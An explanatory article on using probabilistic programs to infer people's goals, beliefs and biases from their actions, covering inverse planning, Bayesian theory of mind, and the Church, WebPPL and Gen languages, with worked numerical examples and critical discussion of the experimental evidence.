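# Probabilistic programs as inspectable models of human goals and beliefs

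## What a probabilistic program is and how it infers goals from actions

A probabilistic program is a computer program that makes random choices. Given a result, the computer can also work out which choices probably led to it. Statisticians use such programs to forecast time series, and vision researchers use them to recover a body's pose from a depth image. A smaller group, mostly cognitive scientists and AI researchers, uses them to infer what people want. They write a program in which goals lead to actions, supply a real person's actions, and compute which goals would have made those actions likely.

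*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, gives several reasons to infer people's preferences from their actions. Economists and psychologists would like to know how people trade work against leisure. Recommendation systems need to predict which film or job will suit a user. In the long run, a machine with a more accurate model of human preferences could help with high-stakes decisions in unfamiliar situations. Neural networks trained on people's choices serve some of the same purposes, but a probabilistic program states its assumptions about the person in code that a reader can inspect and change. It is less clear how much of that advantage remains beyond small examples.

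The person whose actions are visible is called the *agent*, and the system that infers the agent's goals is called the *observer*. An observer that also acts to help the agent is called an *assistant*. The program is a *generative model*, a step-by-step account of how hidden causes, such as goals and beliefs, produce visible actions.

### A program that infers a goal

The simplest version has four lines:

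```
goal   = draw from the prior over goals
action = draw by the softmax rule, given goal
condition: action is the one the observer saw
return goal
```

The first line draws a possible goal for the agent from the *prior*, which is the probability the observer gives each goal before seeing the evidence, so goals the observer thinks are common are drawn often. The second line simulates an agent acting on that goal. The third discards every run in which the simulated agent acted differently from the real one, and the fourth returns the goal from each remaining run.

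After many runs, the share of survivors with each goal approximates the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the same answer exactly:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

The posterior for a goal equals the *likelihood* (how probable the action is if the agent has that goal) times the prior, divided by the overall probability of the action. That overall probability is the sum of likelihood times prior over every goal on the list, and dividing by it only makes the posterior probabilities sum to one.

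All the psychology is in the likelihood, and most work in this field fills it in with the softmax choice rule:

P(action | goal) = exp(α × U(action)) / Σ exp(α × U(each available action))

*Utility* is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. U(action) is the action's expected utility, meaning the average over the outcomes it might have. The function exp(x) is 2.718… to the power x, which turns any number, negative ones included, into a positive weight. The *rationality parameter* α measures how reliably the agent takes the better option. At α = 0 the agent picks at random, and as α grows the agent comes ever closer to always choosing the best. (Many psychology papers write β for the same thing.)

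People don't always take the best option. If a model assumed they did, a single mistake would rule out the person's actual goal, because every goal under which the action was not the best would get a likelihood of zero, and no later evidence could raise it. In the online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues recommend softmax as a simple and tractable model of imperfect choice, but they note that it covers only random error. It does not fit someone who still smokes every day after years of trying to quit, because those lapses are not random.

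### The donut shop and the café

Suppose a person walks past a donut shop one step away to reach a vegetarian café two steps away. The setting comes from Evans and colleagues, and the numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. Each step reduces utility by 1. Hypothesis H1 gives the café a utility of 3 and the donut shop a utility of 1, and H2 swaps these values. The observer gives each hypothesis a prior of 0.5, and α is 1.

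| | H1: prefers the café | H2: prefers donuts |
|---|---|---|
| Café, net of two steps | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Donut shop, net of one step | 1 − 1 = 0 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Softmax weights (café, donut shop) | 2.72, 1.00 | 0.37, 7.39 |
| Chance of choosing the café | 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.73 | 0.37 / 7.76 = 0.05 |
| Posterior after seeing the café chosen | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The last row is calculated with Bayes' rule: (0.73 × 0.5) / (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.94. Running the program a thousand times gives the same result. About 500 runs draw H1, and in 366 of those the imaginary agent goes to the café. Another 500 draw H2, and 24 of those end at the café. Of the 390 runs that end at the café, 366, or 94 percent, have H1.

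The second column contributes most to the inference. Someone who prefers the café still stops for a donut about a quarter of the time, because the extra step cancels half of the café's advantage, while someone who prefers donuts almost never walks past them.

The posterior also depends on the prior. If the observer had assumed that only one person in ten prefers the café, the posterior for H1 would be 0.63. With the original even prior, a second visit would raise the posterior above 0.99, provided that the person's tastes stayed the same and the two choices were otherwise independent.

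None of this tests whether H1 and H2 were the right hypotheses to consider. The result will also be 0.94 for a person who hates the café's food but has arranged to meet a friend there.

### From one choice to a sequence

A walk is a series of choices, and the standard way to describe such a series is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward or cost of each action. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) illustrates this with golf. The state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball, and an action is a club and a type of shot. A hard shot has a wide spread of possible results, and every shot has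 a cost of 1.

In a sequence of actions, the value of each action must include the value of what follows. Q(s, a) is the expected total utility, minus costs, of taking action a in state s and continuing from there. The softmax rule stays the same, except that Q replaces U. When the effects of actions are certain, as on a clear pavement, the likelihood of a path is the product of the likelihoods of its steps.

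The walk to the café takes this form easily. The first step lies on the way to both places, so it reveals nothing. At the door of the donut shop the person can go in or walk on. Under H1 going in is now worth 1 and walking on is worth 3 − 1 = 2. Under H2 the figures are 3 and 0. The gaps between the options are what they were before, so the chances of walking on are again 0.73 and 0.05. The posterior therefore reaches 0.94 as the person passes the door, before reaching the café. (This leaves out the option of turning back, which a full model would include.)

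### Where inverse planning came from

*Inverse planning* means inferring an agent's goals by working out which goals would have led a planner to act as the agent did. The name borrows from vision research, which treats vision as computer graphics in reverse, going from an image back to the scene that produced it. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2005) set out the idea using the prior over goals, softmax planner and Bayes' rule already described.

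To study how people interpret others' behaviour, researchers showed sixteen adults animations of a mouse running to a piece of cheese from four different starting points. In one condition, the mouse always passed through the same unmarked spot on the way. Viewers at first expected it to go straight to the cheese on its next run, but with each animation they grew more confident that it would take the detour. Earlier accounts of how infants infer goals treated this kind of inference as close to logical deduction, which doesn't obviously allow for such a gradual shift.

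Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, then modelled the agent as a planner solving a Markov decision process and compared several versions with people's ratings of animated paths. The 2009 paper gives the fullest account of this approach. It opens with a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be erratic, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and set off for her next goal. Baker and colleagues turned each explanation into a different model of the agent and added a crude rule based only on the latest move. Participants watched dots travel through simple mazes towards points marked A, B and C and rated how likely each destination was. One group of sixteen judged the goal as the path unfolded. Another sixteen saw the whole path and judged what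 the goal had been at an earlier moment. The correlations between the models and people's ratings were as follows.

| Model of the agent | As the path unfolds | In retrospect |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The 0.97 is less impressive when compared with the bottom row, because a rule with almost no memory does nearly as well on most paths. Most paths point at their destination, so the rule and the planning models differ only in a few cases designed to be difficult. In one, the dot goes around a wall that has a gap in it, and its latest moves fit A and B equally well. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely, since a dot bound for B would have used the gap. The planning models reproduce this preference, but the crude rule does not.

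The correlations measure how closely the model agrees with onlookers. The experimenters laid out the paths through the maze, so there was no real person whose goals the model could recover. The results therefore support inverse planning as an account of how people interpret behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence that it recovers what a real person wants.

Machine learning already had a similar method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a computer observes an agent and tries to recover the reward function behind the agent's behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed that problem in 1998, according to a summary on LessWrong. The two methods overlap so much that the 2009 paper uses both names for the same inversion. In 2005 Baker and colleagues said that they differ in their hypotheses. The utility functions of conventional inverse reinforcement learning have little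 structure, whereas people attribute particular kinds of goals, such as reaching an object or reaching it by a certain route. A short list of natural goals lets the observer conclude a lot from a few steps, but the observer can never infer a goal that is missing from the list.

Both approaches have an advantage over learning from data what people with a given goal tend to do. If someone puts a new wall across the maze, for example, a planner can work out the new shortest route, while a record of past routes is little help.

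### Church, WebPPL and Gen

Baker and colleagues derived separate inference equations for each model of the agent in their mazes. This was normal practice, and it made every change of assumption laborious. Different kinds of probabilistic model also lacked a shared notation. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum point out in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought* that a grammar cannot be written as a graphical model, or vice versa.

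Church was an attempt at a single language for probabilistic models. In *Church* (2012, first presented in 2008), Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues added random primitives to a dialect of the programming language Lisp, along with an operation called `query`, which runs a program subject to a condition. The modeller writes only the model, and generic algorithms do the inference. The simplest definition of `query` is a few lines of Church that rerun the program until the condition holds. Because this can take very long when the condition is rarely true, they also built a method that starts from one run that meets the condition and gradually changes its random choices.

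Goal inference relies on nesting one query inside another. Church can express planning as a query that draws a first action at random, conditions on getting the reward, and returns the action. The paper's example is a children's game in which a player must get past position 5 and, after moving on a red light, may have to return to the start. The planner often moves on red near the start, where it has little to lose, and does so less often as it nears the finish line. A second query, wrapped around that planner and conditioned on the moves someone actually made, models an observer inferring the player's goal. Goodman and colleagues acknowledged that their implementation was too slow for typical machine learning applications.

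WebPPL, created by Noah Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller, brought these ideas to a restricted form of JavaScript, so models can run in a web page. Two online textbooks use it to teach models of agents. Its `factor` statement makes the softmax rule easy to write. A `condition` statement rules out some runs entirely, while `factor(x)` adds x to the logarithm of a run's weight. If a program draws an action uniformly and then calls `factor(alpha * expectedUtility(action))`, each action has a weight proportional to exp(α × expected utility), which is the softmax rule. *My WebPPL page*, a personal collection of WebPPL programs, notes that the language hasn't been updated for a while and needs an old version of Node.js, the software that runs it outside a browser.

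Gen is designed to speed up inference. Cusumano-Towner, Saad and colleagues (2018) argue in *Gen* that one automatic algorithm rarely suits every problem and that practitioners end up customising inference. Gen therefore separates the model from the inference code, which users can write themselves in the language Julia. Every random choice in a model has a name, and a finished run produces a *trace*, a record in which anyone can look up each choice's value by name. Models can also call neural networks.

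One of Gen's benchmarks involves inferring where a person or robot is heading from a series of positions, using a model of the agent that includes a path planner from robotics. A thousand inference steps took 0.77 seconds in Gen's restricted modelling language, 2.57 seconds in the rival system Turing and 3.14 seconds in Gen's more flexible language. The restricted language was faster on this problem because its restrictions let the compiler work out in advance what needs recomputing.

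### Three senses of "inspectable"

People who call these models inspectable may mean any of three things, and a system can have one without the others.

Probabilistic programs may be called inspectable because a person can read their assumptions. The café program shows two hypotheses that start out equally likely, a penalty of 1 per step, and an α of 1. A critic who thinks that walking is pleasant can dispute the step penalty. A reward model, the neural network that many AI developers train to score outputs by human preference, has no line of code that states such an assumption. But the café program is easy to read because it is only ten lines long. If a model calls a path planner, or a neural network as Gen allows, a reader may have to trust that part without being able to check it.

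They may mean that someone can query the posterior. The observer holds probabilities for named hypotheses, which can be used to answer more than one question. The probability of H1 is 0.94. The probability that this person will choose the café again tomorrow, averaged over both hypotheses, is 0.69, up from 0.39 before the walk. These answers are exact because the example is tiny. In larger models the computer estimates them from samples, so they can be inaccurate even when the question is clear.

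Calling a program inspectable may also mean that a person can change one part, hold the rest fixed and see how the results change. In the web textbook *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, by Goodman and Tenenbaum, Sally presses button b on a vending machine. Button a gives a bagel nine times in ten, and button b gives a cookie nine times in ten. Sally picks a button with probability proportional to its chance of delivering the food she wants, so an observer puts the probability that she wants a cookie at 0.9.

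If we edit one line so that b gives a bagel or a cookie with equal probability, the inferred probability that Sally wants a cookie falls only to 0.7, because someone who wanted a bagel would probably have pressed a. If both buttons instead give a cookie nine times in ten, the observer learns nothing from the same press about what Sally wants.

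## Inferring beliefs and desires together

The café program assumed that the walker knew where both shops were. But people act on their beliefs, and some of those beliefs are false. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds the door locked. He probably wants a book and thinks the library is open on Sundays. But he might be almost sure it is closed and need the book so badly that he tries anyway. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and be heading for the night drop box.

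Different combinations of belief and desire can lead to the same action. A student is next to a Korean food truck, where lunch has a utility of 10 for him. A Mexican truck may be around the corner, three steps away, and each step lowers his utility by 1. Call the utility of Mexican food U and the student's probability that the truck is there p. If he goes to look and finds it, he gets U − 3. If it isn't there, he walks back and gets 10 − 6 = 4. Looking is the better choice when p × (U − 3) + (1 − p) × 4 is more than 10, which simplifies to U > 7 + 6/p. A student who is 90 percent sure of the truck should go if U is above 13.7. At 50 percent U has to be above 19, and at 20 percent above 37. An onlooker who sees him set off can't tell whether he mildly prefers Mexican food and is confident the truck is there, or craves it and thinks the truck is unlikely to be there. Seeing what he does once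 he finds out can help the onlooker distinguish these cases.

### The agent's own uncertainty

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is a Markov decision process in which the agent does not see the state directly. The agent receives observations that depend on the state, and keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each state the world might be in. After each observation the belief changes by Bayes' rule:

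new belief in a state ∝ P(observation | that state) × old belief in that state

The agent uses Bayes' rule to work out where the trucks are, and the observer uses it to work out what the agent wants and believes.

To choose an action, the agent averages each action's reward over the states it considers possible. In the notation of lecture notes from MIT (2026), the expected reward of action a under belief b is the sum over states s of R(s, a) × b(s). The notes also show that changes in belief form a Markov decision process, with beliefs in place of states. This makes planning possible in principle, but it takes a lot of computation because even a world with two states allows infinitely many beliefs, one for every probability between 0 and 1.

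This kind of planner gathers information without a separate drive to explore. Turning the corner has value for the student because what he sees there can help him choose better. If a window were closer to him than the corner, the planner would in some cases send him to the window first.

### What the student sees, believes and does

Psychologists use the name *theory of mind* for the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and perceptions. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, modelled it by running a POMDP in reverse. They call the result Bayesian theory of mind, or BToM. For a single action, the posterior is proportional to a product of three likelihood factors and a prior:

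```
P(percept | situation)
× P(new belief | percept, old belief)
× P(action | new belief, desires)
× P(old belief, desires, situation)
```

The percept factor is computed from the map's geometry. From any point on the map, the agent sees whatever is in its line of sight. The 2011 version also included a small chance that the agent fails to notice something in plain view.

The belief factor is the update given above. There are three trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) and two parking spots. Once the student sees the Korean truck in the near spot, the far spot must be empty or hold the Lebanese or Mexican truck.

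The action factor is the softmax rule, with expected utilities based on the agent's beliefs rather than the truth. Baker and colleagues fit α to the participants' ratings, and the best values were 2.5 in one experiment and 1.5 in the other. So α here describes how reliable onlookers think the student is, not how reliable any student actually is.

The prior spreads probability roughly evenly over a grid of possible tastes and starting beliefs. In the 2011 version, each truck could have one of seven utilities from −20 to 100. That makes 343 combinations of tastes, and the computer had to solve a POMDP for each.

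### The student who turned back

In the central example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck nearby. He walks past it and around a building, where he finds the Lebanese truck, then goes back to the Korean truck. People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least, and that he expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. A program that treats goals as places on the map, as the maze models did, cannot infer that he prefers Mexican food, because the Mexican truck never appears in the animation.

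An example with nine hypotheses is enough to show the reasoning. Each hypothesis pairs one of three possible favourite trucks with one of three things the student might expect in the far spot, and all nine start out equally likely. Walking past the Korean truck has a likelihood of 0.9 if he expects his favourite to be in the far spot, and 0.1 otherwise. Going back to the Korean truck after seeing the Lebanese one has a likelihood of 0.9 if his favourite is Korean, 0.1 if it is Lebanese, and 0.5 if it is Mexican, since either truck could then be his second choice. These illustrative numbers give the following posterior.

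| Favourite | Expected Lebanese | Expected Mexican | Expected nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Lebanese | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Mexican | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 1 |

After he has passed the Korean truck but before he turns back, Lebanese and Mexican each have a 0.44 probability of being his favourite. Turning back breaks the tie, and the final order is Mexican, Korean, Lebanese, the same order people give. The observer has to infer his beliefs and desires together because learning about his tastes also changes the estimate of what he believed. In the table, the probability that he expected the Mexican truck is 0.59 overall but 0.82 if Mexican is his favourite.

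An onlooker can use the same reasoning to learn facts about the world. If the student goes behind the building and does not come back, an onlooker who can't see the far spot can still infer that a truck is parked there and that the student prefers it to the Korean one.

### Two experiments and three rival models

In the first experiment, sixteen volunteers from MIT's pool watched short animations of this kind and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought was in the far spot before he set off. Baker and colleagues created 78 scenarios by varying the buildings, the trucks present, the starting point and the path. They analysed 73 of them.

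The second experiment instead asked 176 people recruited online to infer where the food carts were. The experimenters told them that a student prefers Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts are sometimes closed. Participants saw only the student's path through a space with three halls, and rated how likely each of the six possible arrangements of the carts was. In one of the 19 scenarios, the student can see the north hall at the start, goes to look in the west hall, and comes back to eat in the north. Participants overwhelmingly placed the Burmese cart in the north, the Afghan cart in the west and the Colombian cart in the east. If the Afghan cart had been in the east, the student would have gone on to check whether it was open, so he must have turned back because he found it closed in the west.

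The researchers compared BToM with three alternative models. In TrueBelief, the student knows where everything is. In NoCost, the student doesn't care how far they walk. MotionHeuristic includes no mental states and uses a set of weights to convert movements towards or away from each spot directly into ratings. The researchers calculated the correlations with people's average ratings by cross-validation, fitting each model on some scenarios and testing it on the rest.

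| Model | Desires (first experiment) | Beliefs (first experiment) | Cart locations (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief assumes the student knows where every truck is, so it can attribute only true beliefs to him, and its belief ratings are unrelated to people's. It also does worse on desires. A student who knew where every truck was would have no reason to look behind a building and come back, so the model cannot explain well the walk that reveals his taste for Mexican food.

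Because NoCost represents beliefs, its failure is less obvious. But it treats walking as effortless, so the student might as well check the far spot whatever he expects to find there. A long detour is evidence of a strong desire or a confident belief only because walking takes effort.

The 2011 study included another reduced model, NoObs, in which the student starts with a belief and never changes it. Its correlations were 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs, compared with 0.90 and 0.76 for the full model. NoObs can explain a student who turns around only by giving him a very odd belief from the start.

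MotionHeuristic is the most difficult alternative to dismiss, because it matches people's belief ratings as well as BToM does. Baker and colleagues reply that its predictions mostly fall into two clusters with little variation inside each, and that it does worst of all the models on desires. It also needed new weights for each experiment, 10 for the first and 48 for the second, whereas BToM kept the same structure in both. That reply is fair, but the belief ratings in the first experiment are still weak evidence for a model of the mind over a set of cues.

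The 0.91 for desires also calls for caution because the 73 scenarios fall into only seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" or "checks the far spot and returns". Once the researchers controlled for type, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's desire ratings was only 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. People's desire ratings hardly varied within a type, so the model had little left to predict, but the test in effect has seven data points rather than 73. The corresponding correlation for beliefs was 0.28. The rival models' scores in the second experiment are very uncertain, and the 95 percent interval for MotionHeuristic runs from 0.10 to 0.83.

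The researchers left out five scenarios because the student took a longer route than any combination of belief and desire in the model could justify. The 2011 analysis included these scenarios, and they account for most of its largest mismatches between the model and people's judgments. People readily offer judgments about someone who is behaving oddly, but BToM can account for odd behavior only through the random error in its softmax rule.

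### Asking the model in ordinary language

A table of nine hypotheses is easy to read, but with thousands, people need a way to query whether the agent held a particular belief. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that takes a sentence about an agent's beliefs and returns a number for how plausible it is.

In the puzzle, a player crosses a maze to collect one of four gems while an onlooker watches. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each door opens only with a key of the same colour. Keys may be inside closed boxes. Only the player knows what is in the boxes, but the onlooker can infer the contents from the player's route. In one maze, the player picks up a red key, which is useful only for reaching the circular gem, and that gem also requires a blue key. The player then walks past box 1. A sensible player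 who knew of a blue key in box 1 would have stopped for it, so the sentence "the player believes that there is a blue key in box 1" becomes very improbable.

The system gets to this answer in three steps. A large language model, given a few examples, translates the English sentence into a logical formula. "She thinks there is a blue key in box 2" becomes:

```
(believes player
  (exists (?k - key)
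    (and (iscolor ?k blue) (inside ?k box2))))
```

Separately, a program written in Gen lists every combination of goal and box contents and gives each a weight. After each move the player makes, the program multiplies each combination's weight by the softmax likelihood of that move under that combination. The score is the total weight of the combinations in which the formula is true, divided by the total weight of all combinations.

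Ying and colleagues tested this with 100 participants and 18 mazes, each paired with two sentences, some of which contained "not", "and" or "or". The model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.93 for the player's goal and up to 0.92 for the sentences. On the sentences, the correlation was 0.04 for a baseline in which players always move physically closer to their gem, ignoring the need for keys. It was 0.19 for a baseline that never updated on the player's moves, and 0.64 for one in which the player always knew what was in the boxes.

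Ying and colleagues obtained the correlation of 0.92 by starting every sentence at a probability of 0.5, so that the score reflected only the evidence from the player's moves. When they used the ordinary posterior, which also depends on how likely each sentence was before the player moved, the correlation was 0.86. For example, if two boxes are each equally likely to be empty, to hold a red key or to hold a blue one, "there is a red key in box 1" starts at 0.33, and "there is a red key in box 1 or box 2" starts at 0.56 because it is true in more cases. People seem to ignore these starting probabilities. The score that best matches their judgments is therefore a measure of evidence, and someone who reads it as the probability that the sentence is true will sometimes be misled.

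The player in these mazes knows everything, so the 2024 system cannot represent false or uncertain beliefs. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) removed that restriction in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*. Their model, LaBToM, infers what a player who can't see into the boxes believes about them, just as BToM infers what the student expected behind the building. Its formal language treats words like "might", "likely" and "knows" as statements about how much probability the player assigns to something. When the language model translates sentences into this formal language, a grammar restricts it to well-formed formulas. LaBToM's scores correlated highly with people's ratings across these expressions, including claims that the player was mistaken. Reduced versions of LaBToM matched people less well, as did the general-purpose models GPT-4o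 and Gemini Pro, though those two are now old.

Someone who doubts an answer can read the formula to check whether it correctly translates the question. In the food-truck table, "he expected the Mexican truck" would score 0.59, and "he wanted Mexican food and expected to find it" would score 0.48. However, questions can only use terms that the model includes. The maze program has terms for keys, colours and boxes, but none for what the player thinks of the person watching.

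### Agreeing with onlookers and being right about the agent

As in the maze studies, all of these correlations compare a model's inferences with those of onlookers, and the student who wanted Mexican food was fictional. Related work on other kinds of behaviour has the same limitation. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) modelled how people infer a game-show contestant's motives from a single decision to share the prize or try to take it all. The model's inferences were very similar to people's, but the researchers had made up the decisions, so there were no real motives to compare them with.

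A theory of how people infer each other's beliefs and desires should reproduce the mistakes that onlookers make. But an assistant that brings someone lunch needs to work out what that person wants, even when an onlooker would guess wrong.

Baker and colleagues suggest that people may in fact be efficient when they walk towards food, in which case onlookers who assume efficiency will often be right. In other settings, people may expect others to be more rational than they are, and a model could then be correct about the onlookers but wrong about the person they are watching. Even the walking case is unsettled, because researchers still have no agreed model of how people plan when they navigate and search, according to Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024) in *Approximate planning in spatial search*.

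Testing whether an inference is right requires independent evidence of what the agent thought. *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds* describes one way to get it. People took part in mock job interviews and then reported what they had been thinking, and the researchers scored other people's guesses against those reports. Participants had little reason to lie, since they were there for useful feedback and only the researchers would see the reports. It is harder to rule out that people are sometimes mistaken about their own thoughts.

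*Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness* also checked people's inferences against real answers. Participants saw a stranger's answer to one question about the stranger's views and predicted the answer to another. They became more accurate with feedback, so their unaided guesses had left room for improvement. A model fitted to the judgments of untrained observers is therefore also fitted to their mistakes.

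## Writing human error into the model

The textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* describes Fred, a smoker whose lapses don't fit the softmax rule. He still wants to quit, and he knows what smoking does to his health. An observer who treats his lapses as random noise will get his preferences wrong.

Suppose an observer considers two hypotheses, that a day with cigarettes is worth 1 more to Fred than a day without, or that it is worth 1 less. With α at 1, the chance that he smokes on any given day is 73 percent if he prefers smoking and 27 percent if he doesn't. Seeing Fred smoke on ten days therefore multiplies the odds that he prefers it by about 22,000. A lower α only makes the odds grow more slowly. Under softmax the worse of two options never has more than an even chance, so an observer who keeps seeing the same choice will eventually conclude that the person prefers it.

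This observer would predict Fred's next cigarette very well, but an assistant that relied on it would keep Fred supplied with cigarettes. Evans and colleagues warn that a model can predict behavior well and still fail to identify what a person values.

False beliefs don't explain Fred's smoking either. In a POMDP, beliefs change only in response to observations, and a craving changes what Fred wants without giving him new information about the world. The model therefore can't explain a cigarette he later regrets by saying that he briefly believed it was worth it. Lowering α until smoking looks like a slip creates a different problem. The same α applies to everything else he does, so the model would predict erratic behaviour there too, and Fred may be careful with his money.

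### Hyperbolic discounting

In their 2016 study, Evans and colleagues replaced some of the random noise with a specific bias called *time inconsistency*, the tendency to make plans and later abandon them. The standard formula for it is hyperbolic discounting:

value now = utility / (1 + k × d)

Here d is the delay before the outcome arrives and k sets how steeply the agent discounts. With k = 0 the agent cares about the future as much as the present.

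If k = 1 and delay is measured in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55, so the agent takes the $100. A month ahead, $100 on day 30 is worth 100/31 = 3.23 and $110 on day 31 is worth 110/32 = 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 comes, the choice is again between 100 and 55, and the agent takes the $100. An agent who discounted by a constant proportion, say half for each day, would never switch, because the extra day would always halve the value.

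The same formula can produce Fred's behavior. Suppose a cigarette gives him a pleasure of 2 at once and a harm of 3.5 a day later. Smoking today is worth 2 − 3.5/2 = 0.25, so he smokes. Smoking tomorrow, judged from today, is worth 2/2 − 3.5/3 = −0.17, so he plans to stop tomorrow. He can repeat this every day for years. Without discounting, each cigarette is worth 2 − 3.5 = −1.5, and an observer whose model includes k can infer that he would be better off without it.

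### Naive and Sophisticated agents

A person's plan depends both on how they discount the future and on what they expect to do later. Evans and colleagues use two types of agent from economics. A *Naive* agent assumes that its later self will weigh the options as it does today, while a *Sophisticated* agent correctly foresees that it will be tempted.

Their example again uses the donut shop and the vegetarian café, on a map with two branches of the donut chain. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the second branch, and she goes in and eats a donut. Her route makes little sense for someone without a bias. If she wanted a donut, the first branch was closer, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Beth has similar tastes but reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

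One bias leads to both walks in the following example, whose numbers are illustrative. A donut is worth 5 at either branch and the café is worth 12. The first branch is three steps from the start and the second is four. The café is six steps away by the short route and seven by the long one. Each step adds one unit of delay, k is 1, walking has no other penalty, and both agents always take the option they value most.

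| Plan, judged at the start | Alice (Naive) | Beth (Sophisticated) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the first donut branch | 5/4 = 1.25 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| Take the short route to the café | 12/7 = 1.71 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Take the long route to the café | 12/8 = 1.50 | 12/8 = 1.50 |

Alice picks the short route. At the door of the second branch, a donut is worth 5 and the café, two steps further on, is worth 12/3 = 4, so she goes in. Beth knows she would do the same. For her, the short route leads to a donut in four steps, which is worth only 1, so she takes the long route. If the long route were closed, she would go to the first branch, since she would end up with a donut anyway. If the café were worth more than 15, both women could walk past the donuts.

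In the model, the expected utility of action a in state s at delay d is:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + k × d) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

The average is over the next state s′ and over a′, the action the agent expects to take there. An agent that is really acting, as opposed to imagining, uses d = 0. In WebPPL, two short functions carry this out. One chooses an action by softmax and the other computes expected utility, and each calls the other, since judging an action requires a prediction of the agent's own later choices. The two types differ in one argument:

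```
nextAction = sample(agent(nextState, delay + 1))   // Naive
nextAction = sample(agent(nextState, 0))           // Sophisticated
```

With `delay + 1`, the agent imagines a future self that still discounts from today's point of view, whereas with `0` it imagines one that chooses as it will when the time comes. A reader who thinks people foresee their temptations can run the inference again after changing only that argument to `0`.

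### Inferring tastes and biases together

The observer doesn't know whether someone is Naive, Sophisticated or free of the bias. Evans and colleagues therefore describe an agent by five unknowns: its utilities, its starting beliefs, its type, its k and its α. They give each an independent uniform prior over a limited range, divide the continuous unknowns into a grid, and compute the posterior exactly by enumeration. Each restaurant also has two utilities, one on arrival and one a step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting now and disappointing afterwards.

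In the model, Alice's walk implies that either her choices are extremely noisy or she is Naive. If she is Naive, she must prefer the café to donuts enough to set out for it, but not enough to resist the donuts. In the example above, the café's utility must be between about 9 and 15.

In one example, the same person goes out three times, ending up at the donut chain twice and at the café once, by Beth's long route. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café, and the figure rises if the prior makes very noisy choices less likely. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the café visit as noise.

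Evans and colleagues showed the same three outings to 50 people, and 54 percent said the person preferred the café. This is close to the model's figure, but that figure is a single observer's degree of confidence, not the share of people who gave an answer. With 50 yes-or-no answers, the 95 percent margin of error is about 14 percentage points (the paper gives 7), so the result is compatible with an even split. It is evidence against the idea that most people simply infer a preference for whatever someone chooses most often, but only weak evidence that they reason about temptation.

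In two other experiments, the experimenters asked about temptation directly. In one, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's and scored four explanations for it from 1 to 3. The explanations were common answers from a pilot study, such as wanting variety or finding the café too far away. Giving in to temptation scored highest for Alice, and avoiding temptation scored highest for Beth. But the participants had already seen the person choose the café on two earlier outings, and they knew the person had accurate information about the restaurants, so the experimenters had made the main rival explanations much less plausible.

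In the other experiment, participants saw only one walk, with no history, and the person might be misinformed. They wrote explanations in their own words, 31 of them for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories. This time, false beliefs and plain preferences were more common explanations than temptation. For example, Alice might not have known that the first branch was open, or she might like the second branch better. Beth might have been heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. The three most likely explanations under the model matched those people gave most often, and the reason is easy to trace. Temptation produces these walks only if the utilities fall in a narrow range, whereas a mistake about opening hours can produce them under many different preferences.

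When applied to real people, a program that can represent temptation won't infer it everywhere. But it needs some history, or some information about what the person believed, to distinguish weakness from misunderstanding.

### Switching a bias off

Since k is a separate parameter, an inspector can set it to zero, rerun the inference and see which conclusions depend on it. For the three outings, this changes the inferred preference from the café to the donut shop, so anyone who objects to the conclusion knows to question the assumption about k.

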